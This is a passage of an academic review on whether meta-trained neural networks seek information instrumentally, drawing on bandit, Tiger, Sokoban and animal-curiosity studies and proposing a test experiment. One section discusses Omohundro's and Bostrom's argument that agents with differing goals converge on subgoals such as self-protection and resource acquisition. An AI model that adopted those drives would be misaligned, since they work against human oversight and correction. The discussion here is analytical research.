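In the two-step task, a network can make the same choices as a planner by following a good habit. Similarly, a network that pulls the informative arm first may be comparing possible futures or just repeating a move that training rewarded. Researchers have tried to find out which by working out what training should produce and by examining the networks' internal activity.

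### Why training favours a belief

In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain why a network with memory should learn to track a belief over tasks without being programmed to. One of their examples is a network that predicts coin tosses. Each lifetime uses a new coin, whose chance of heads can be anything from 0 to 1. The network sees the tosses but never this chance.

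Suppose a coin lands heads on three of its first four tosses. Coins that favour heads do this more often, so they make up most of the training lifetimes that start this way. Across all those lifetimes, the next toss is heads two times out of three. A network that minimises its prediction error should therefore give heads a probability of 2/3, which is also the answer from Bayes' rule. For any set of tasks, the best prediction is

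P(next | past) = Σ over tasks [ P(task | past) × P(next | task, past) ]

where P(task | past) is the current belief. The network never has to calculate this sum. The training data already reflect it, and the network only has to fit the data.

To make these predictions, the network has to remember the relevant parts of the past. For a coin, the numbers of heads and tails are enough. Twenty tosses have over a million possible sequences but only 21 possible tallies. Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 recurrent units on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its internal states. The states formed nearly the same grid as the tallies.

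The argument also covers agents that choose actions, but how they use the belief depends on the training objective. A network trained to copy an expert who already knows each task becomes a Thompson sampler. For a network trained to maximise total reward, the ideal result is the Bayes-optimal policy. In the eleven-armed bandit, the Thompson sampler would never pull arm 11, but the Bayes-optimal network would pull it first. Both networks need to track the same belief, so finding a belief inside an agent does not show that it seeks information.

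Ortega and colleagues assume that training finds the best solution and that the network can represent it. Even then, the network may remember more than it needs, and its behaviour on histories it did not see in training depends on how well it generalises. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) adds that an agent can act exactly as a Bayesian would without computing beliefs internally. In the eleven-armed bandit, however, remembering the clue is the same as tracking a belief, because after one pull of arm 11 a correct belief is just the number of the target arm.

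### Comparing networks with ideal agents

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks whose ideal solutions can be calculated. Ten were prediction tasks, such as guessing the next toss of a coin or the next draw from a bell curve with an unknown mean. The other four were two-armed bandits with independent arms. Every lifetime had 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks on each task.

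They first compared behaviour. In the prediction tasks, they measured how far the network's probabilities were from the ideal ones. In the bandits, several policies can be equally good, so they compared total reward instead. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the ideal agents on both measures. The ideal bandit agents used the Gittins index, which is only approximately optimal for a 20-pull game.

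Similar behaviour can come from different internal processes, so they also tested whether each agent could simulate the other. An ideal bandit agent's internal state is a tally of wins and losses for each arm. The researchers trained a separate network to translate the meta-RL network's state into a tally, and another to translate in the opposite direction. They then asked two questions about each translation:

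- How close is the translated state to the state the other agent actually had after the same history?
- If the other agent continues from the translated state, does it make the same choices?

Translating from network to tally worked well on both counts. Translating from tally to network worked less well, since the network's choices from the translated state did not always match the ideal ones. This is probably because the networks store unnecessary details. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same tally, but they may leave a network in two different states, and no translation can turn one tally into both states.

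In the bandit tasks, the researchers could often recover the tallies about as well from untrained networks as from trained ones. A large random network tends to end up in a different state after each history, so a flexible enough decoder can recover the tally from that state. Recovering a belief from a network's activity therefore does not show that the network learned to track the belief or uses it.

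The tests cover only part of what matters for information-seeking. These bandits had no arm that was useful only for its information. The researchers also compared the agents' bandit states on histories the trained network had produced, so the comparison leaves out situations the network had learned to avoid.

Lambrechts and Bolland (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured how the contents of a network's memory change during training. As their networks learned to estimate the value of each action, their internal states carried more information about hidden facts that affected reward and less about those that did not. A random network would not show this selection. The measurements are correlations, so they do not show that the agents used these beliefs to choose actions.

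Experiments that change the internal state give stronger evidence. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports such an experiment on language models predicting sequences from a process with a hidden state. Linear probes recovered the correct belief from the models' activity, and altering that part of the activity changed their predictions. The task did not involve exploration, so the experiment shows only that a belief can influence what a network does next.

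### Networks that buy a clue and misuse it

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the translation test to tasks in which an agent has to gather information. It compared RL² with an otherwise identical version that learns its memory by predicting future observations and rewards, much as VariBAD does.

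One task was the eleven-armed bandit, without the one-hot reward code that Wang and colleagues had used. The predictive network learned the ideal policy. RL² learned to pull arm 11 first but did not use the result consistently, and its internal states matched the ideal beliefs poorly.

The clue from arm 11 may have been useful to RL², even though the agent seems at first to have learned to pull that arm out of habit. A network that could use only half of the ten clues would earn at least 12.55 on average by pulling arm 11 first, compared with 11.0 from the best search without a clue. Training would therefore still favour pulling arm 11 first, even though the network couldn't use the clue in some lifetimes.

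Another of their tasks, Tiger, shows why an agent's alternatives matter. One of two doors hides a tiger, and opening it gives a reward of −100. The other hides a treasure worth 10. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which gives −1 and an unreliable hint. Opening a door at random gives −45 on average, so listening has the highest immediate reward at the start. Listening gives up immediate reward only when the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. If hints are right 80% of the time, one hint makes the agent 80% sure and a second matching hint makes it 94% sure, so it gives up immediate reward only if it keeps listening after that.

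Both networks did nearly as well as the ideal agent in the easier versions of Tiger. In the hardest version, where the tiger moved and the hints were less reliable, only the predictive network did. It also coped better when hints that had been right 70% of the time in training became 80% reliable, averaging −15.9 to RL²'s −25.6. This suggests that the predictive network had learned a way of combining hints that works at more than one level of reliability.

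### Look-ahead, stored policy or habit

A trained agent that pulls arm 11 first could be doing any of three things:

- **Look-ahead at decision time.** The agent predicts what would follow from pulling arm 11 and from searching blindly, then chooses the better future.
- **A stored policy acting on a belief.** The agent keeps track of what it knows, and its weights already link each state of knowledge to a good action. The comparison of futures took place during training.
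- **A habit.** The agent starts with arm 11 whatever it knows and whatever the clue is worth.

Ortega and colleagues' theory fits the stored policy best. Their method for learning a Bayes-optimal policy uses much the same prediction error as the dopamine theory, so the estimated value of arm 11 gradually comes to include the benefit of knowing the target. The agent can then choose arm 11 without predicting anything.

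Behaviour in simple tasks won't settle whether an agent tracks beliefs or follows a learned heuristic. In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) compared an RL² agent with a second agent whose memory they cleared after every episode. After the first episode, they told the second agent which task it was in. One task was a bandit with ten pulls in which one arm always gave 1 and the other always gave 0. Both agents guessed on the first pull and then chose correctly, for an average total reward of 9.5. Alver and Precup conclude that RL²'s memory acts as a belief about the task. But an agent that repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss would also average 9.5, so the experiment can't rule out that RL² learned a rule like this instead.

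Some earlier experiments are evidence against a fixed habit. The networks that Binz and Schulz trained on the Horizon Task chose the lesser-known machine more often when more choices remained. But a stored policy could also produce this behavior, since training included both short and long games.

Good choices alone are not enough evidence that an agent looks ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets out a three-step test: find parts of the network's activity that represent future actions or their effects, check that the network uses them to form and revise plans, and change them to see whether its behaviour changes. The researchers applied the test to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Simple probes of the network's activity predicted where it would push each box far better than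 probes given only the board. When the researchers altered the plans, the network followed the altered ones.

A look-ahead agent should also choose better when it has more time to compute. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that plans decoded from the same type of network predicted its moves much more accurately when it had extra steps of computation before acting. These networks were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and can see the whole board, so they had no hidden task to discover. Still, they show that training on reward alone can produce look-ahead.

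The table shows how similar tests could work in the eleven-armed bandit, where the habit is to pull arm 11 whenever the target is unknown.

| Test | Look-ahead | Stored policy | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force four pulls of ordinary arms that all pay 1, leaving one pull | Tries a new ordinary arm | Tries a new ordinary arm, if training covered similar cases | Pulls arm 11 |
| Vary the payoff of arm 11 and the number of pulls, and show the agent both | Pulls arm 11 only when it is worthwhile | The same, for familiar combinations | Always pulls arm 11 |
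| Allow extra computation before the first pull | Chooses better in close cases | No change | No change |
| Alter the network's internal estimate of what follows arm 11 | Choice changes | No such estimate to alter | No such estimate to alter |

Researchers could run the first test on the original network of Wang and colleagues, without retraining it. With one pull left, the correct choice is an untried ordinary arm, which gives an average reward of about 1.67, while arm 11 gives at most 1. A correct choice would be strong evidence against this habit. A wrong choice would be harder to interpret, because a trained network rarely encounters four failed pulls in a row and might behave strangely when it does.

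The last test gives the most direct evidence for look-ahead, but no published study seems to have tried it on a meta-RL agent that gives up reward for information. The 48-unit network of Wang and colleagues seems unlikely to plan, since it updates its memory only once per pull, whereas the Sokoban network updates each of its three layers three times per move.

The three possibilities may not cover every network. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained a transformer on navigation tasks modelled on rodent experiments. The transformer's strategy fitted neither standard model-free learning nor standard planning. It stored partial calculations in its memory as it gained experience, then used them when it had to choose. An agent like this does some of its look-ahead before the decision and some during it, so it might pass some of the tests in the table and fail others.

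### Information as a convergent subgoal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals would share certain subgoals, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in 2012 and included gathering information among the subgoals.

The theory of ideal agents supports this, because information never has negative value for such agents, whatever they are rewarded for. But Omohundro and Bostrom's argument is about agents that choose actions for their consequences, and nobody has shown that the networks in these experiments do that at decision time.

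One version of the argument does not assume that the agent plans. If training covers many tasks, each with a hidden fact that affects which actions earn reward, finding out that fact helps in nearly all of them, while most other habits help in only a few. Training should therefore strengthen the tendency to find things out, even if the agent never considers why it is useful. The experiments provide some support. Wang and colleagues rewarded their networks for payoffs from slot machines, and Yiu and colleagues rewarded theirs for coins behind doors. Neither group rewarded information directly, but both sets of networks learned to give up a payoff for it.

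This might also happen without anyone setting out to train on many tasks. Ortega and colleagues consider a network with limited memory that learns from one endless stream of data. Because its memory has a finite number of possible states, it must return to at least one of them repeatedly. Each return is like the start of a new lifetime, with the same memory but a different situation in the world. Training on a long enough stretch of the stream therefore works like training on many tasks. They demonstrate this for prediction, not action. They point out that designers can't easily control what such a system learns to learn, and connect this to open problems in AI safety.

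The main reply is that these agents learned to explore because their training tasks rewarded it. Lange and Sprekeler's networks never tried the uncertain arm when exploring would not have made up for the lost reward. In Norman and Clune's bandit task, where exploring meant giving up immediate reward, most of the RL² agents stopped exploring even though it would have earned far more overall. If training removes exploration when it doesn't increase total reward, and sometimes when it does, we should not expect every capable agent to explore.

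The skill may also be narrow. Alver and Precup cite reports that RL² did badly on tasks outside its training. In one case, a simulated ant that had learned to run forwards could not run backwards. Alver and Precup attribute such failures to the network's memory, which cannot form a correct belief about a task it was not trained on. Without a correct belief, the network would be unable to identify what information to gather. Ortega and colleagues likewise stress that what a network learns depends on careful design of its tasks, and they know of no theory for predicting which tasks will produce a given ability.

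The reply is strongest against the idea that any trained agent will seek information. It is weaker against the version without planning, which already assumes that the training tasks reward information-seeking. A wide range of training tasks may include some that do, since many practical problems involve finding something out. The remaining disagreement is about how far the behaviour spreads beyond those tasks.

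None of these experiments directly tests whether agents with different goals come to share the subgoal of gathering information, because each one trains its networks on a single kind of reward. An experimenter could change the eleven-armed bandit so that an extra input sets the goal in each lifetime, such as finding the target, avoiding it, or pulling the arm next to it. The network would train on some of these goals and then face a new one for which the clue from arm 11 was just as useful. If it pulled arm 11 first, it would have learned something more general than a response to its training goals. The experimenter should also include a new goal for which the clue is useless, such as pulling arm 3 every time, because a network that had only learned to start with arm 11 would do so there too.

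## Is paying for information the mark of instrumental information-seeking?

A greedy or random agent can gain information without seeking it. The gain is harder to dismiss as incidental when the agent chooses an action that it has learned yields less immediate reward than another, especially if it then acts on the result.

The strongest example is arm 11 in the bandit of Wang and colleagues. An agent that cared only about immediate reward would never pull it. An agent that chose at random would pull it first in one lifetime out of eleven, so it would do so in ten lifetimes in a row only about once in 26 billion tries. An agent that wrongly expected a high reward from arm 11 would have no reason to go straight to the target afterwards.

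Wang and colleagues compare this to humans and animals, which also "sacrifice immediate reward for information gain". They cite a 2009 experiment by Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, but it is a poor match. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Curiosity*, explain that the monkeys chose between two gambles with the same odds and the same prizes. One gamble showed immediately whether the monkey had won, and the other made it wait to find out. The monkeys reliably chose the early news, but they gave up no reward to get it and could not use it. In later experiments, monkeys chose early news even when they had to give up reward for it.

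### Paying for news that changes nothing

Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, had monkeys choose between two gambles, each with a 50% chance of paying out. For each gamble, a bar showed how much the monkey could win, and a colour showed whether the gamble was informative. If the monkey chose the informative gamble, a cue then showed whether it had won; otherwise the cue was unrelated to the outcome. In both cases, any drink came after the same 2.25-second delay, and the monkey had no decision left to make.

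The two monkeys preferred the informative gamble even when its prize was smaller. They accepted winnings up to 25% lower, according to the University of Rochester, where the first author worked. If the other gamble's prize was 100 units, they would accept as little as 75, losing up to 12.5 units per gamble on average.

The monkeys therefore behaved much as the network did with arm 11, reliably choosing an option that visibly offered less reward in order to get information. The difference is when the information came. Kidd and Hayden's example of information-seeking with an outside purpose is someone who pays a small sum to learn how a gamble will turn out before deciding whether to take it, whereas the monkeys gave up reward to learn the outcome after they had decided.

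People do this too. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, ran a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing with equal probability. While players waited for the result, they watched five cards turn over, one every three seconds. They could choose a set in which a majority of black cards meant a win, or a set whose colours were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, deducted only if they won. The players knew their choice could not affect the lottery.

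The 40 players in the first experiment chose the informative set on 44% of trials and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings. If the four prices were equally common, they would have given up about 11% by always choosing the informative set. They chose it less often as the price rose, but still chose it sometimes at 5 cents.

Occasional careless choices could explain those purchases, since any carelessness produces a purchase rate above zero. They don't explain why players strongly preferred the informative set when both sets were free, because a careless player with no interest in the news would choose each set half the time. Bennett and colleagues also found that a model that maximised expected winnings fitted 37 of the 40 players better when it included a dislike of staying uncertain. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* replicated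 the main results with 22 people, who chose the informative set on between 15% and 100% of trials.

People will endure pain as well as give up money for information. In *When knowledge hurts*, participants accepted even strong pain on nearly half the trials to learn the result of a coin-flip lottery early. In a gambling game in *The Lure of Counterfactual Curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama, 2021), people paid to find out how much they could have won. Finding out mostly made them feel regret, and it did little to help their later play or even harmed it.

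One objection is that the animals misunderstand the task and think the cue helps produce the reward. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* tested this by recording when monkeys licked in expectation of a drink. When an earlier cue had already shown whether the drink would come, they licked just as vigorously whether or not they had found the later cue. They still looked for the later cue, even though they apparently did not believe that finding it earned them the drink.

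The payment may not be for information at all. Pigeons will choose an option that gives food 20% of the time over one that gives it 50% of the time, if a cue after the first option reveals whether food is coming. Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, explain this by the pleasure of looking forward to a reward. In their model, the value of a cue is

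reward + (h₀ + c|δ|) × anticipation

where h₀ and c are constants and δ is the prediction error when the cue appears. Good news after an uncertain choice is a pleasant surprise, so δ is large and the wait becomes more enjoyable. A cue that confirms a certain reward is no surprise, so δ is zero. If the wait is long enough, the boosted anticipation can outweigh the missing food.

The model accounts for an odd result from 1990, in which some pigeons preferred a 50% chance of food to certain food when the delay was long. A dislike of uncertainty can't explain that choice, since the certain option has no uncertainty.

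*Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, an account from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, reports that mice also give up reward for advance information about water, and choose it more often when they have to wait longer. The researchers leave open whether the mice value information itself, dislike uncertainty or enjoy the anticipation. Any of these motives would lead a mouse to give up reward for information, even if it never used what it learned.

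### What a curiosity bonus buys

Artificial agents give up task reward for useless information if their designers reward curiosity. The standard example is the noisy television. An agent in a maze gets a bonus whenever it fails to predict what it will see next, which encourages it to explore. If the maze contains a television showing random static, the agent can never predict the next image, so it stops exploring and watches the screen to keep collecting the bonus.

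To calculate the loss, suppose we add a twelfth arm to the bandit of Wang and colleagues. The new arm gives no reward but shows one of 1,000 pictures, drawn at random on every pull. The agent's bonus is the surprise of each observation, −log p, where p is the observation's probability. The twelfth arm then gives a bonus of log 1,000, or about 6.9, on every pull, for a total of 34.5 over the lifetime. Pulling arm 11 and then the target gives 20.55 in reward and only 2.3 in surprise, so the agent would watch pictures for the whole lifetime and earn no reward.

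Rewarding information gain instead of surprise would stop this, because the agent learns nothing from pictures it knows to be random. But suppose the twelfth arm showed one picture throughout the lifetime, chosen at random at the start. The first look would then provide information worth the same 6.9, even though the picture has nothing to do with the other arms. The best plan would be to pull arm 11, look at the picture once and pull the target three times, giving up a reward of 5 to learn something the agent can't use.

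The same problem appeared in a real experiment with HyperX, whose agent kept walking into traps until its exploration bonus faded. The agent gave up reward for novelty but did not learn in training to use what it found.

*Comparative curiosity* describes a strict definition of curiosity with three conditions: the animal gives up reward for information, the information brings it no strategic benefit, and it gives up more when more information is on offer. Only the second condition separates curiosity from instrumental information-seeking, so a researcher who measured only the reward given up could use the same data to support either conclusion.

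### Losing reward without looking for anything

An agent can also lose reward by wandering. The transformer in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* sometimes walked into walls repeatedly, which delayed its reward and gave it little information. The paper proposes assessing agents by how much immediate reward they give up to gather information that helps in later episodes, which is close to the criterion discussed here, but it reports total reward instead.

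An experiment can rule out aimless exploration only if it includes an option that gives up as much reward as the informative one but reveals nothing. Wang and colleagues' bandit task has no such option, because every arm except the informative one, arm 11, has a higher expected reward at the start. The task could usefully include a decoy arm with the same average reward as arm 11, but whose reward is unrelated to the target.

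Payment can also occur without training having rewarded it. Pseudo-Thompson sampling, if the transformer does it, would be an example.

### Looking for information that is free

An agent can also seek information for a purpose without giving up any reward. The VariBAD agent that searched a grid without revisiting cells lost nothing by searching, and neither did the networks that learned Harlow's task. Training selected both behaviours because they led to later reward. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* reports that monkeys looked into tubes for hidden food more often when the food's location was ambiguous than when it was obvious. Looking takes little effort, but the monkeys still did it more often when they needed the information. They also looked in 44% of the obvious cases, so some of the looking had another cause.

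An agent may be right not to give up reward for information. With two pulls left and a target worth only 1.5, an ideal agent would not give up 0.50 to pull arm 11 first. An agent that refused that trade but accepted it with three pulls left would give better evidence that it seeks information for a purpose than one that accepted it every time.

An agent may also not give up reward for information because it never learned to, like most of the RL² networks in Norman and Clune's bandit task, where exploring requires giving up immediate reward. Those networks were not seeking information, so a test based on whether an agent gives up reward classifies their behaviour correctly. But the result doesn't show that the information had no value, or that the networks could not have used it if given it.

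In *Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic exploration*, Jahn, Grohn and colleagues (2023) separated the usefulness of information from the need to give up reward for it. They gave three rhesus monkeys a version of the Horizon Task with either one choice or four. Before choosing, a monkey saw four sample payoffs, each between 0 and 10 drops of juice. In some sessions it then saw only the payoff of the option it chose, and in others it saw the payoffs of both. Choosing the poorer option could improve later choices only when four choices remained and the monkey would not otherwise see that option's payoff.

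When the monkeys saw only one payoff, their first choices depended less on expected payoff in long games than in short ones. When they saw both, game length made no reliable difference. The original Horizon Task lacked this second condition as a control. The result suggests that the monkeys' extra variability was a way of exploring rather than a result of harder decisions.

The monkeys gave up more reward when information was useful, but they did not explore where they would learn most. They tended to avoid the more uncertain option, and neither the game length nor the type of feedback reliably changed this. Blanchard and colleagues also studied rhesus monkeys, and theirs gave up reward for information they could not use. Since the same species can give up reward for both useful and useless information, it makes more sense to classify particular choices than to call an animal or a network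 an information-seeker in general.

### Useful now, or useful in the past

Information-seeking can be called instrumental because the information is useful now, or because the tendency to seek it was useful in the past. Kidd and Hayden suggest that evolution may have favoured a general policy of seeking information, because information is usually worth having. A monkey with this policy would give up reward for information it can't use, but it would have the policy because seeking information had helped its ancestors.

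The same could happen to a trained network that kept pulling arm 11 out of habit after the clue had become useless. Calling the behaviour instrumental would correctly describe its history but not what the network was responding to.

The distinction matters most when circumstances change. An agent that searches because the information is useful now will stop once it becomes useless, but one that searches only because the information was useful in training may keep giving up reward to get it.

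### A fuller set of checks

The table lists six checks and what each would rule out. The "limit" is the largest expected loss of immediate reward that the agent will accept for the information.

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The agent knows of a better-paying alternative | Greedy choice, and mistakes about payoffs |
| The limit rises with the number of choices left | A fixed habit, and a liking for information that ignores the time left to use it |
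| The limit rises when the information would improve later choices more | A fixed value for every piece of information |
| The agent pays nothing for useless information or for an action that reveals nothing | Curiosity, surprise-seeking and wandering |
| The agent uses what it learned | Buying without understanding |
| Training gave no reward for information | A preference that the designer built in |

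Raising the prize is the easiest way to raise the value of information, but it can also make useless information more sought after. Kidd and Hayden report that the monkeys in the gambling task gave up more for the news when the stakes were higher, although the news was always useless. In *When knowledge hurts*, people likewise sought the news more when the possible rewards were larger or further apart. To check whether information-seeking depends on the value of the information, an experimenter should therefore change how much the information helps without changing the prizes, for instance by making the clue less reliable.

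The next table applies the checks to the main experiments. A dash means that the reported results don't settle the question.

| Experiment | Better alternative known | Limit rises with horizon | Limit rises with value | No payment when useless | Later use | No information reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative arm, networks | Yes | – | – | Partly: pulled it only once | Yes | Yes |
| VariBAD's grid | No | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
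| DREAM's sign | No | – | – | – | Yes | No |
| First-Explore, costly bandit | Yes | Experimenter sets it | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Harlow's task, networks | No | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Horizon Task, people | Yes | Yes | – | Partly: paid less in short games | – | Unknown |
| Horizon Task, macaques | Yes | Partly: more variable choices | – | Partly: no horizon effect when information was free | Yes | Unknown |
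| Horizon Task, networks | Yes | Partly: chose the lesser-known machine more | – | Partly: chose it less in short games | – | Yes |
| Advance cue, monkeys | Yes | – | – | No | Not possible | Unknown |

The checks answer different questions, so adding up the passes would be misleading. VariBAD's agent and the Harlow networks fail the first check only because their tasks never required them to give up reward. DREAM's agent fails it for the same reason, but its training also rewarded information directly, so its visit to the sign can't show that task reward alone would produce the behaviour.

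The informative-arm experiment has the clearest evidence of an agent giving up reward for information and then using it, but no one has tested whether the network would stop if the information were no longer useful. In the Horizon Task, experimenters changed how useful the information was and the players responded, but no one knows what experience and evolution had rewarded the people or monkeys for. The networks that Binz and Schulz trained on the task avoid that problem. However, their results are choice frequencies, which don't distinguish information-seeking from noise.

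The column on the value of information is empty because the experiments that varied this value in networks never let a single network know how useful the information would be before it chose.

### One agent, every check

All six checks could be run on a single network in a modified version of the bandit of Wang and colleagues. It keeps the ten ordinary arms, one of which (the target) gives a reward of 5 while the others give 1, and adds two special arms, a clue arm and a decoy. Each special arm gives 1.4 minus an amount p, so pulling one instead of an untried ordinary arm loses exactly p on average. The clue arm also displays the number of an ordinary arm, which is the target with probability c. The decoy displays a number unrelated to the target. The two special arms swap places at random between lifetimes, and an input identifies which is which.

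Before the first pull, the network also receives inputs for the amount of reward it would give up to get the clue, the number of pulls left, the reliability of the clue and whether the target will move at random after every pull. In some lifetimes, another input indicates that the clue will appear for free after the first pull, whichever arm the network chooses.

The experimenter trains the network on total reward over all pulls, with no bonus for novelty or information, then freezes the weights. The network's limit in each condition is the amount of forgone reward at which it chooses the clue half the time. Blanchard and colleagues used this method to measure how much their monkeys valued early information. The table shows the limits for an ideal agent, which for a perfect clue are the same as for the original arm 11.

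| Pulls left | Clue always right | Clue right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 8.40 | 3.07 |
| 5 | 10.40 | 3.73 |

With five pulls left, an ideal agent that uses one to get a clue that is right half the time expects 13.33 from the other four. It tries the arm the clue shows, stays if that arm is the target and otherwise searches the rest. With the 1.4 from the clue arm, its expected total is 3.73 more than the 11.0 from a blind search. If the clue is right less than 22% of the time, a blind search is better even when the agent gives up no immediate reward for the clue, because a blind pull might find the target.

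The ideal limit is also zero for the decoy, for a target that moves after every pull, and for a clue that will appear anyway. Adding 5 points to every arm on every pull would raise the stakes without changing any of the limits. A network whose limits rose with the stakes would resemble the curious monkeys.

The lifetimes with a free clue would also show whether the network can use information it didn't buy. If it went to the right arm after a free clue but never bought one when doing so was worthwhile, it would have failed to learn to buy clues. If it bought clues and then ignored them, it would resemble the RL² agent that Kuo and colleagues found misusing arm 11.

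Training might fail for the reasons Norman and Clune describe, so the immediate reward lost by looking at the clue should start at zero and rise gradually. Early in training, a network that can't yet read the clue would then lose nothing by looking at it. Some combinations, such as four pulls with a half-reliable clue, should be left out of training to test whether the network can combine the horizon and the reliability or has only memorised a limit for each case. The experimenter should train many networks and report each one's results separately instead of averaging them.

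The experiment also needs networks that should fail the test. One could receive a bonus for surprise, and another a bonus for information gain. With a large enough bonus, both should give up reward to learn the decoy's number, if it is random and stays fixed for the lifetime, and to learn the location of a target that is about to move. If their limits looked the same as those of the network trained on reward alone, the test could not detect curiosity.

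The results of Bennett and colleagues suggest that many people playing the same game for money would pay a little to know where the target was, even if it was about to move.
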